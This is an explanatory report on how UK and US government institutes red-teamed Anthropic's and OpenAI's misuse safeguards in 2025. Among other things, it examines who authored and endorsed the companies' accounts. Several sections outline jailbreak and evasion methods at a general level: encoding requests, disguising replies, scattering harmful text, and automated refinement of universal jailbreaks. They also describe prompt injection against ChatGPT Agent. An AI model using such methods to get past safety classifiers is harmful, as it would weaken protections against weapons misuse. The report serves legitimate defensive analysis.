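# Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 accounts of government red-teaming of their safeguards

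## What was tested, and by whom

On 12 September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies that make the AI models Claude and ChatGPT, each published an account of how government specialists had attacked their safeguards. The specialists came from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), two public bodies that test advanced AI systems. They attacked with the companies' permission to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. The two accounts, referred to here as the September posts, are Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). They deal mostly with misuse safeguards, measures that stop users from getting seriously harmful help from a model. OpenAI's post also covers the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product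 that browses the web and acts on its user's behalf.

### The two institutes

UK AISI's mission, according to the British government's page *AI Security Institute*, is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its staff do research and develop and test protective measures. The institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the minister for science and technology, explained in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better fitted the institute's focus on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that the institute had also stopped looking at social harms such as bias, and quoted a critic from the Ada Lovelace Institute,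 a research body, who feared that nobody else would take them up. The press release that announced the new name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. Anthropic, whose safeguards the institute tests, was therefore also a partner of the government that runs the institute.

US CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency within the US Department of Commerce. It too began under another name, the US AI Safety Institute. Under that name it signed agreements with both companies in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into US CAISI on 3 June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S.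 Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists the center's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, for instance in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The center is also meant to be industry's main point of contact in the government and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. The list does not include a power to license, certify or block a model.

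The American body seems to have changed its name again since then. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and says its officials had been reporting informally to a White House office. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

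The 2025 testing was voluntary. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes "ongoing voluntary collaborations", and both companies also use the word voluntary. Neither institute licenses models or certifies them as safe. Companies can release a model without taking part, and those that do take part receive a list of weaknesses and some advice. In August 2026 the White House settled a framework for testing models' hacking abilities, which was also voluntary, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1, one of its 2026 models, out of UK AISI's pre-release testing altogether.

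The institutes test models' capabilities as well as their safeguards. Capability tests measure what a model can do. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes one that the two institutes ran jointly before that model's release in December 2024. The safeguard tests of 2025 assumed that the model might be able to do something dangerous, and measured how hard an outsider would have to work to make it do so.

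### One request and the layers it meets

The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document OpenAI published with the product, describes how two models should check a message, such as a request for working instructions to produce a dangerous virus. First, a fast, separate model called a classifier decides whether the conversation concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model called the monitor sorts the content by OpenAI's categories of biological risk. The most serious category covers help with weapons that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. The next covers detailed laboratory assistance that could serve a vaccine as well as a weapon, followed by a category for general scientific explanation.

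OpenAI also trained the model that answers the user to refuse every request for help with weapons and to keep its answers on dual-use topics general. If it gives a dangerous answer anyway, the classifier and the monitor check that answer too and can withhold it. Calls to outside tools go through the same check.

In the last layer, which covers user accounts, automated systems and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, search conversations for people trying to make a weapon. OpenAI bans those it finds and may notify the police in extreme cases. Repeated attempts to beat the filters therefore give OpenAI more chances to notice an attacker.

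OpenAI's own measurements give some idea of what each layer catches. Against difficult prompts from red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, the model's training alone produced a safe answer 87.9% of the time, so about one hard prompt in eight depended on the later layers. The topic classifier caught 96.0% of biology-related material. OpenAI tested the second monitor on a deliberately hard set, which included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. It caught 83.8% of what it should have stopped, and about a third of what it flagged was acceptable biology. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to reduce misses. Multiplying the three miss rates would give a very small but meaningless number, because the test sets differ and a single trick may beat two layers.

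Anthropic's layers work in much the same way. Claude is trained to refuse, and the company also runs Constitutional Classifiers, language models that read the user's messages and Claude's replies in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its staff write a "constitution" of prohibited, borderline and clearly permitted uses, generate artificial conversations of each kind from it, and train the classifiers on those. When the classifiers launched with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also has slower monitors that analyze conversations afterwards, a bounty of up to $26,000 for anyone who reports a serious way past the safeguards, and contractors who watch forums and black markets. The company estimates in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025)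 that it can often repair a weakness within one to ten days.

Anthropic exempts vetted customers with a legitimate need from its real-time classifiers, and OpenAI was building a similar programme. OpenAI also sells GPT-5 to developers who build their own products on it, so it may not know who is making a request. The GPT-5 system card introduced an identifier that developers can assign to each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one user without affecting the others.

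Both companies put these protections in place as a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and Anthropic had not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards.

### Why universal jailbreaks come first

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. An ordinary jailbreak may work for only one question, while a universal jailbreak works for most of the harmful requests in a domain. Universal jailbreaks are much harder to find. In a public challenge, Anthropic invited people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an earlier version of its classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four did so on all eight. Those four took an estimated 50 hours on average, and the fastest took an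 estimated 33.

Answers that get past a filter often lack detail, so even a successful jailbreak may give the attacker less than they wanted. Testers measure this loss by comparing the answers with those of a helpful-only model, a version of the model that wasn't trained to refuse. In Anthropic's challenge, the helpful-only answers scored higher on seven of the eight questions. The comparison probably overstates the loss, as Anthropic acknowledges, because contestants moved on as soon as they had a passing mark. Anthropic reserves the phrase "highly effective universal jailbreak" for an attack that works across questions and preserves most of the model's ability, though both properties are matters of degree.

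Both companies rank universal jailbreaks first because of the attacker they have in mind. For Anthropic this is someone with a basic scientific or technical education, and for OpenAI a novice who wants to acquire or create a known biological threat and use it. Making such a weapon is slow and often fails, and a beginner would get stuck repeatedly. Anthropic expects such a person to need dozens of answers over weeks if not months, and OpenAI also assumes a span of weeks or months. A jailbreak that yields only one answer is therefore of little use, because the attacker needs another for the next question and every failed attempt adds to the flags on the account. A universal jailbreak works across many questions, and once someone posts it online, people who could never have found it themselves can use it. Anthropic regards publicly available universal jailbreaks as the most important threat.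 In May 2025 it expected highly effective ones to be publicly available on one day in five to ten, or less often.

The focus on universal jailbreaks depends heavily on an assumption about time. Anthropic concedes that a novice might get a useful plan from a model in a short session and then carry it out alone over months. It provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis, and it accepts that its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough. When it announced the safeguards, Anthropic said they do not aim to defend against non-universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's threat model also covers a model helping experts to create or modify known biological threats, and an expert would presumably need fewer answers than a beginner. Outsiders can only partly judge these choices, because Anthropic keeps the details of its threat models internal and OpenAI published a summary of a longer internal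 report. In a later risk report, Anthropic still considered publicly known universal jailbreaks first and the other variants afterwards. The same priority shaped the government testing, in which UK AISI's team set out to find universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's biological safeguards.

### Attacks by the user and attacks on the user

In all these cases the attacker is the user, but with ChatGPT Agent the user can also be the victim. The agent reads web pages, can run code, and may have access to the user's email or files. An outsider can plant instructions in a page the agent is likely to read, hoping it will follow them instead of the user's. OpenAI calls this prompt injection; when the outsider gains control of the agent, it is usually called agent hijacking. The result may be stolen data, an action the user never intended, or a wrong answer.

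Safeguards against biological misuse help little here, because a biology monitor would not flag a stolen email and a ban would fall on the victim's account. OpenAI's other measures include training the agent to ignore stray instructions, running separate filters, and having the agent ask for the user's approval before it buys something or sends a message. The agent also stops on sensitive sites when the user becomes inactive. At launch, OpenAI also restricted the agent's network access and turned off its memory.

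OpenAI's September post covers both security and misuse. US CAISI worked on the security of ChatGPT Agent, and UK AISI worked on safeguards against users who seek help with biological misuse. Anthropic's post is about misuse, but its use of the term "prompt injection" can mislead. The post applies the term to some attacks in which the tester acts as a malicious user and targets the classifiers.

### The documents

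The following documents, all from 2025, make up most of the public record of this testing and the safeguards involved. The institutes' two notes are short and refer readers to the September posts.

- **May:** Anthropic's safeguards report, with its companion on activating the protections. The policy group ARI, in ARI's *Securing AI through defense in depth*, dates the activation to 22 May.
- **17 July:** OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent.
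- **7 August:** OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.
- **12 September:** the September posts by Anthropic and OpenAI.
- **12 or 13 September:** the note by the AI Security Institute. Its staff wrote that the companies had shared their accounts "today", which points to the 12th; Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, gives the 13th.
- **25 September:** US CAISI's note, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025).

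## Who wrote and approved the accounts

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the September posts and published them on their websites. The two institutes supplied many of the facts and welcomed the publication, but attached their names to very little of the content. It is not publicly known whether anyone at either institute checked the drafts or had a right to change them.

People often call the posts joint or co-authored, but those words don't distinguish between five acts: writing the text and answering for its wording, supplying facts for it, checking a draft for errors or secrets, publicly endorsing all or part of it as correct, and publishing it, which includes deciding when it appears and what it leaves out. An organisation can do any one of these without the others. A tester who gives a company a list of weaknesses has supplied facts for whatever the company later writes, without agreeing to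 any of it. An official who checks that a draft reveals no attack method may have no opinion on whether the safeguards are any good.

### The two company posts

In both posts, "we" means the company. Anthropic published its post among its announcements, and OpenAI filed its own under "Global Affairs" and "Safety". Neither post lists an institute or its staff as an author. Anthropic ends its post by thanking the technical teams at both institutes, which suggests that those teams didn't help write it.

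The institutes supplied much of the material in these accounts. OpenAI reports that US CAISI's team at first thought the weaknesses it had found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker. OpenAI almost certainly learned this from someone at US CAISI. UK AISI's findings led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and its team met with OpenAI's about once a week. Anthropic describes daily contact with its government partners during critical phases. Some entries in its list of findings have no grammatical subject and begin with verbs such as "Discovered" and "Built", as people often write when noting their own results. Anthropic's staff may have taken these entries from a summary by the testers, but the grammar is only weak evidence of this.

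Anthropic recounts what the testers found but reports no judgement by either institute. The judgements in its account are its own, for instance that it has patched certain weaknesses and that the institutes' work has "materially improved" the security of its systems. It mostly refers to "government red-teamers" without separating the British from the American ones, so neither institute is on record, even second-hand, as the source of any particular finding about Claude.

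After describing the work on its biological safeguards, OpenAI states that "UK AISI's view" is that the full system became substantially stronger during the collaboration. This is the only place in the two posts where a company reports an institute's assessment of its safeguards. OpenAI paraphrases the view and does not name an official or link to anything UK AISI had published.

It is also unclear where UK AISI's view ends. The next two sentences, on how much effort the later attacks took and how likely monitoring would be to catch an attacker, are not attributed to anyone. They could be the institute's reasons or OpenAI's own explanation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, suggests they are OpenAI's. There the company made much the same argument in its own voice, and in wording close to September's, about one of UK AISI's jailbreaks, which it said would have set off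 numerous flags during its creation and eventually led to a ban. Only the first sentence can safely be credited to UK AISI, and only as OpenAI's report of what the institute thinks.

The system card also summarises tests by METR, a research nonprofit, of whether GPT-5 could act autonomously in dangerous ways. OpenAI referred readers to METR's full report, so anyone can compare it with the summary. OpenAI also summarised UK AISI's safeguard tests, but did not refer readers to a fuller account. OpenAI wrote in the same paragraph that US CAISI had also tested safeguards and that both institutes had tested the model's abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, but then gave results only for UK AISI's safeguard tests.

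### The institutes' two notes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its note at almost the same time as the companies' posts. It said it was pleased that Anthropic and OpenAI had shared insights into their collaborations, and referred readers to "their blog posts" on the companies' websites. The word "their" shows that UK AISI treated the posts as the companies' work, and it is the most direct evidence on authorship that either institute has given.

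The institute itself also confirms that it works with developers to find vulnerabilities and strengthen safeguards, and that its evaluations benefited from in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. This supports what both companies had written about their openness with the testers. However, the note contains no findings. It does not name a model, give a number of vulnerabilities, mention a repair or include the view that OpenAI attributes to UK AISI.

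That absence has several possible explanations. UK AISI may have agreed to OpenAI's sentence and seen no need to repeat it. It may have been willing to let OpenAI report a judgement that it would not issue under its own name. Or OpenAI may have described a more guarded conversation too favourably. UK AISI is not known to have objected publicly, which is weak evidence that the sentence is accurate, since a government body has an interest in correcting a company that misreports its views. But the institute depends on voluntary access to OpenAI's systems, so it might let a mild overstatement pass. On balance, UK AISI probably held roughly the view that OpenAI reports, but outsiders cannot tell how firmly or with what reservations.

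The timing is some evidence that UK AISI saw the posts in advance. Its staff describe the posts' contents, so someone there had read them. The note's text points to 12 September, but UK AISI's own list of publications dates it to the 13th, a Saturday. Both dates may describe a single release, since it was already Saturday in Britain if the companies posted late in the day in California. If the note came out after the posts, UK AISI would have had a few hours to read the finished versions, but public bodies seldom publish statements on a Saturday without planning to. UK AISI probably knew the posts were coming and may well have seen drafts, though that would not mean it had a say in the wording.

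NIST did not publish US CAISI's note until 25 September, and it covers results in more detail than the British one. According to NIST, the companies' posts describe "concrete security improvements made as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations". The fairest reading is that US CAISI endorses the statement that the companies made changes because of its work and that the changes made their systems more secure. The quoted words could be only a summary of the posts, but NIST does not add "according to the companies", and it writes in its own voice that US CAISI worked with them to identify security issues. US CAISI would also be unlikely to claim credit for improvements it doubted. It does not endorse any estimate of how much more secure the systems became, and it does not mention a retest, meaning a new test by the institute of the repaired system in actual use. Like UK AISI, it names no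 model or product.

The purpose of the American note also affects how far readers can rely on it. It opens by saying that President Trump's AI Action Plan gave the center the task of working with American developers and protecting the private sector from AI security risks, and it presents the work with the two companies as an example. Its closing paragraph, on "best practices in metrology and standards development for AI models", matches almost word for word a passage in the White House's memorandum of understanding on technology with the British government. The note is an agency's statement that it is doing its job, written with policy documents to hand and without drawing on test data.

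NIST says US CAISI completed its research and evaluations in partnership with UK AISI, which does not fit easily with the companies' accounts. OpenAI treats the two institutes' tests as separate pieces of work and mentions no British role in US CAISI's test of the agent. The institutes may have shared methods or results privately, or NIST may have been referring to the work on Anthropic's classifiers. It is therefore unclear what "joint" means even for the two governments' work.

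### The documents sorted by act

The table below covers the main 2025 documents. A point is "documented" if one of the parties states it in a published text or if it is plain from the document itself, "inferred" if the evidence makes it likely, and "unknown" if no public information settles it.

| Document | Wrote it | Supplied facts | Checked it before publication | Endorsed it | Published it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
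| Anthropic's safeguards report, May | Anthropic (documented) | Anthropic (documented); the institutes, through their early tests of the classifiers (inferred) | Institutes: unknown | Institutes: no mention in either note (documented) | Anthropic (documented) |
| ChatGPT Agent system card, July | OpenAI (documented) | OpenAI (documented); UK AISI, which began testing in May (inferred) | Institutes: unknown | Institutes: no mention in either note (documented) | OpenAI (documented) |
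| GPT-5 system card, August | OpenAI (documented) | OpenAI and UK AISI (documented) | Institutes: unknown | Institutes: no mention in either note (documented) | OpenAI (documented) |
| Anthropic's September post | Anthropic (documented) | Anthropic and both institutes (documented) | UK AISI saw it in advance (inferred); US CAISI's part and any right to change it: unknown | UK AISI: the access it received. US CAISI: improvements, in general terms (both documented) | Anthropic (documented) |
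| OpenAI's September post | OpenAI (documented) | OpenAI and both institutes (documented) | UK AISI saw it in advance (inferred); US CAISI's part and any right to change it: unknown | As for Anthropic's post; UK AISI's reported view: OpenAI's word only | OpenAI (documented) |
| UK AISI's note, September | UK AISI (documented) | UK AISI, with links to the posts (documented) | Companies: unknown | Companies: none known | UK AISI (documented) |
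| US CAISI's note, September | US CAISI or NIST staff (inferred) | US CAISI and the posts (documented) | Companies: unknown | Companies: none known | NIST (documented) |

The writing and publishing columns are the easiest to fill in, but even in them "documented" refers to the organisation responsible for a text. An institute employee could have suggested a sentence in either September post without any outsider knowing.

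The column on checking is the least complete. Only the people who took part could fill it, and none of them appears to have described publicly how the posts were produced. The posts and notes name no testers. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, the fullest press report from that month, quotes the two companies' posts and a doctoral student at New York University, but nobody from either institute.

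### What the government agreements cover

Any rule about approving the accounts would probably be in the testing agreements. Anthropic refers to its "respective agreements" with the two institutes, so it has one with each. The agreements do not appear to have been published by the parties or released under freedom of information law.

The only source for the American agreements of August 2024 is an announcement in which NIST described a separate memorandum of understanding with each company. The memoranda provide for access to models and for joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The American institute also planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with its British counterpart. The announcement does not mention who may publish results or who must approve a statement, but it is only a few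 paragraphs long, so the omission is weak evidence that the memoranda lack such terms.

By the time OpenAI wrote its September post, it had signed a new agreement with the American institute. The GPT-5 system card mentions a "newly signed, updated agreement" with US CAISI that allows for scientific collaboration and for evaluations before and after a model's release. OpenAI does not give the agreement's date or other terms. It is unknown whether Anthropic had also signed a new agreement by then. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that when the US government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, a spokesperson said the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda. NIST said in its release that the parties had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce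 secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. This may refer to the agreement OpenAI signed in 2025 or to a later revision. It is also unknown whether the negotiators discussed publication.

The British government has published two memoranda in full, but neither governs the tests. Both come from the science ministry, DSIT, to which UK AISI then belonged. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei signed on 13 February, deals mainly with public services, science and economic growth. One paragraph commits both sides to continue research on capabilities and security risks through Anthropic's partnership with the institute. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) dates from 21 July, when UK AISI was testing OpenAI's safeguards. It raises the possibility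 of a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute. Neither memorandum has a clause on publishing test results or on approving what the other side writes about them.

Both memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, and both are "without prejudice to any binding agreements". That phrase allows for a binding agreement but does not prove that one existed, because lawyers often include it as a precaution. UK AISI received unreleased safeguards and helpful-only models, and a company would normally want a confidentiality agreement before sharing these. Any such agreement could well include rules on publication that bind the institute, the company or both.

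Like the two earlier memoranda, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (December 2025) contains nothing about publishing test results, which suggests that texts of this kind do not cover the subject. It does have a section of general terms, which the earlier two lack. The memorandum sets a duration of 36 months, covers data protection and future government contracts, and promises UK AISI priority access to Google DeepMind's models.

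The American government has been unwilling to release even general documents about its testing. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had not published its August framework for testing models. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and concerned the framework, which is separate from US CAISI's agreements with the two companies. It suggests that the government would also resist a request for those agreements.

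No approval process for the September posts is public, and several arrangements would fit the evidence equally well. The agreements may forbid either side to use the other's name without consent, in which case an official at each institute signed off on the posts. The institutes may have had the right only to remove dangerous detail. The companies may have sent drafts as a courtesy, or told the institutes only when the posts would appear. Which of these happened makes a large difference to how much OpenAI's sentence about UK AISI's view reflects government judgement. OpenAI has described the terms it uses with private assessors, but its agreements with governments may be different.

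### What UK AISI will publish itself

In February 2024, UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, described its general approach to publication in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or security-related information. It would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. It did not intend to call any system "safe", did not guarantee that its feedback was accurate, and left developers responsible for releasing their models. The policy contains no rule about what developers may publish on the institute's work.

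Under these principles, UK AISI could agree with OpenAI's sentence, because it says that safeguards became stronger over time without calling the system safe. But if the institute gave this view as feedback to OpenAI, its own terms mean that it did not vouch for the view's accuracy. Readers who see "UK AISI's view" in a company's post could easily take it for a firmer judgment.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, its staff write and approve an evaluation plan and a draft report of the results before they begin work on the model. Research directors and outside advisers give feedback. This settles the methods and the kinds of claims in advance, because time is short once testing begins. Nothing suggests that a company's account of the same work goes through these steps. The institute also described strict rules for commercially sensitive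 information, which limit access to those who need it and require code names for the main companies. It was still working out how to disclose findings to a developer when they might bear on national security. Under such rules, a company can describe tests of its own product much more freely than the institute can.

In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI named the models involved, while UK AISI's note named only the companies. The government was still cautious in January 2026, when Kanishka Narayan, a minister at DSIT, was asked in Parliament whether UK AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. He replied that the government gives no running commentary on which models the institute is testing or can access, for commercial and security reasons, and that the institute aims to publish results where possible. His answer is reproduced in Parallel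 Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Public knowledge of which models the institute examined therefore depends largely on what the companies choose to disclose.

### What "joint" can mean

OpenAI's post refers to "joint red-teaming of safeguards against biological misuse", and Anthropic writes that it and the institutes stress-tested the classifiers "together". Both phrases describe the testing, which can reasonably be called joint because the government teams attacked the safeguards while the companies gave them access and fixed the flaws they found. This does not mean that the companies' accounts of the testing are also joint.

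UK AISI has used clearer forms of cooperation elsewhere, so the September arrangement was one of several it could have chosen. Its list of publications includes an October 2025 study of how attackers can corrupt a model's training data, which it describes as "our work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute". In November 2025 it published its own insights from testing several Claude models for misaligned behaviour, one of them before release. In 2024 the two institutes had published reports under their own names. *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, UK AISI's announcement of a research agreement, lists "joint publications" among the things the agreement would make possible, along with shared data and ideas. No published text about the September posts contains a comparable provision. What happened on 12 September can reasonably be called "coordinated disclosure", since all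 the parties evidently knew of one another's plans, but there is no evidence that the posts were co-authored.

Secondary accounts blur the distinction. CyberScoop correctly attributes the main findings to the companies, but it credits engineers at OpenAI with the early belief that the agent's weaknesses were harmless, which OpenAI's post attributes to US CAISI. It also says the companies handed over training data, which neither post mentions. Whittaker, in a law firm's summary, presents the material as key points from the two companies but then makes unattributed claims about what the institutes did, including that UK AISI "strengthened" OpenAI's moderation. OpenAI had written that it made the improvements itself after UK AISI's reports. Whittaker also dates the company posts to 6 October, more than three weeks after they appeared. UK AISI's note only points to those posts, but the wrong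 date makes them look like a follow-up to a government announcement.

The wording of a citation can prevent most of this. "OpenAI reports that UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities" is accurate and shows the reader whom to ask for evidence, whereas "UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities" makes a claim for which UK AISI has published no support. A writer can cite UK AISI directly for the access that the testers received, and NIST for the general statement that US CAISI's work led to security improvements. For the individual findings and the repairs, the only source is the company whose product was being tested.

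## The institutes' tests of Anthropic's classifiers

The institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that screen users' messages to Claude and Claude's replies. Anthropic describes five kinds of weakness the institutes found and what it did about each. It gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the weaknesses were to find. Anthropic has published figures for other tests of the same technology, which allow a partial comparison.

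### From written rules to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains in more detail how Anthropic turns a constitution, its written list of prohibited and permitted uses, into a filter. For example, the constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals but permits lists of common medications and high-school chemistry. Without the permitted entries, the filter would block too much legitimate science. A helpful-only model writes requests and answers in every category. Other models translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks and invent new attacks. Staff add harmless conversations and train the classifiers on all the examples. They can cover a new danger by rewriting the constitution and generating new examples.

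The system in that paper had two classifiers. The input classifier checked the user's whole message, and its training also covered attempts to arrange a reply in code. The output classifier checked only Claude's reply, without the question Claude was answering. This later turned out to be a weakness. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier updated its estimate of p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ), the probability that the finished reply would be harmful (y = 1) given the first k tokens. Once the estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the reply off.

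Sharma and colleagues measured what each safeguard contributed, using a sample of prompts from a bounty programme that paid outsiders for jailbreaks. A helpful-only model gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of the prompts, probably because many attackers had changed their questions so much that even an unguarded model didn't give the forbidden answer. Training Claude to refuse reduced the rate only to about 14%, but adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. This prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

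The research prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the classifiers launched with Claude Opus 4 covered only biological ones. Anthropic was then considering extending them to other weapons. Its reasons for starting with biology are fairly clear from its account of the risk. The previous model had already improved on stand-in tasks for making biological weapons, and Opus 4 did better still. Each added subject would also have meant more refusals of legitimate questions. Anthropic also thought few people would have a reason to attack a narrow filter, because users with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption.

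### What the testers could see

Anthropic gave the government testers prototypes of its classifiers before deployment, along with models whose protection ranged from none to full. A tester could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences. The testers also had helpful-only versions for comparison, design documents, a record of known weaknesses, and the company's safeguards reports. Anthropic also gave them detailed content rules, which included specific prohibited requests and the criteria for evaluating answers.

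Direct access to the classifiers' scores may have been the most useful to the testers. An ordinary user learns only that the system has blocked a message. A tester who sees the score can tell whether a small change has brought the message closer to getting through, and can work towards a successful attack step by step. An attack found this way proves that a weakness exists, but is little indication of how long an outsider would need to find it.

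It is unclear whether both institutes received all of this access. The British work had begun by early February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web summary of the research paper, thanks UK AISI, under its old name, for red-teaming other prototypes.

### Five kinds of weakness

Some early classifiers were vulnerable to what Anthropic calls prompt injection, which here means misleading text in the tester's own message. In the worst cases, the classifiers missed the harmful content entirely. Anthropic says it has patched these weaknesses, but it doesn't use the word "patched" for the other four kinds.

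The testers also developed a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from the standard detection methods. Anthropic decided that blocking this one attack would not be enough, so it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks. This is probably the most important of the five findings, because the restructuring suggests a flaw in the design itself, whereas a gap in what a classifier has learned can often be filled with more training examples.

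Two other kinds of attack involved disguise. In one, the testers encoded harmful requests so that the classifiers didn't recognise them. Anthropic improved its detection in response and says the classifiers can now block disguised content "regardless of encoding method", but it published no test of this very broad claim. The company already knew of the weakness, because several successful contestants in its public challenge that February had used disguises. In the other kind, the testers tailored universal jailbreaks to Anthropic's defences, using more elaborate ways to conceal both requests and answers. Anthropic reports "targeted improvements" to its filters against these jailbreaks.

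Finally, the testers built software that automatically refines an attack over many attempts. Shortly before the post appeared, they had used it to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic says it is using this result to improve its safeguards, but does not claim to have fixed the weakness. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

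Anthropic says the testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment, but doesn't say when each was found. At least some therefore affected classifiers that were already protecting a public product. The post mentions one universal jailbreak under the redesign, more than one under concealment and one under automation, which makes at least four unless the same jailbreak appears under two headings.

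### The redesign

The September post does not explain the new architecture, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), a later paper by Anthropic's staff, describes a likely candidate. It reports that further testing had exposed two classes of attack on the older pair of classifiers. Attackers could scatter harmful material through harmless text, or have Claude disguise its reply so that the output classifier did not flag it. Both closely resemble what the government testers reported.

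Attackers who used these methods got less accurate answers from the model. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Because the two attacks reduced accuracy by different amounts, the researchers worried that someone could find a third that reduced it less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads Claude's reply together with the user's message. Cunningham and colleagues compared it with the older pair by paying outsiders to attack both. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in the older pair in 695,000 queries, and two in the exchange classifier in 226,000. At the older pair's rate, 226,000 queries would have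 produced about four. The exchange classifier did better, but the difference could easily be chance.

The exchange classifier used about 50% more computation than the pair it replaced, so the researchers looked for ways to reduce this. In the final version, a linear probe monitored every conversation. A probe is a simple classifier that uses the numbers Claude computes internally while it writes, so it adds almost no computation. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combined the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Paid attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this version and found one high-risk vulnerability. None of their attacks produced answers to all eight questions with at least half the normal detail.

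A footnote in the paper shows that a bounty can end without a universal jailbreak even when better-equipped attackers could find one. For an intermediate version, which used a small classifier to screen messages for a larger one, the paid attackers found no jailbreak that answered every question. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The researchers do not name these experts, but they thank UK AISI, US CAISI and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, for red-teaming various versions of the system. The larger classifier in that version was built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released after the September post, so these jailbreaks are probably not the ones in the post.

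### The figures for other testing

Readers will most likely compare the September post with the public challenge described in Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report. Four of 339 contestants completed the challenge, taking about 50 hours on average. Even contestants who had seven answers needed at least three more hours to get the last one. In its earlier account of the challenge, Anthropic reported that 13,960 people tried it in all, and judged that only one of the four winning entries used a truly universal jailbreak. It called a second borderline because the contestant had to supply parts of the answer. The May report lists all four under a heading about universal jailbreaks, which makes such attacks look more common than the company's judges had found.

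The 50-hour figure also applies to a different system, the earlier classifier for chemical weapons. The classifiers launched in May were smaller, and Anthropic had set them to block fewer legitimate questions. It warned that they might be less robust than the challenge results suggested. Contestants had an automatic grader that showed when an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would lack. They did not have the classifier scores or internal documents that the government testers received.

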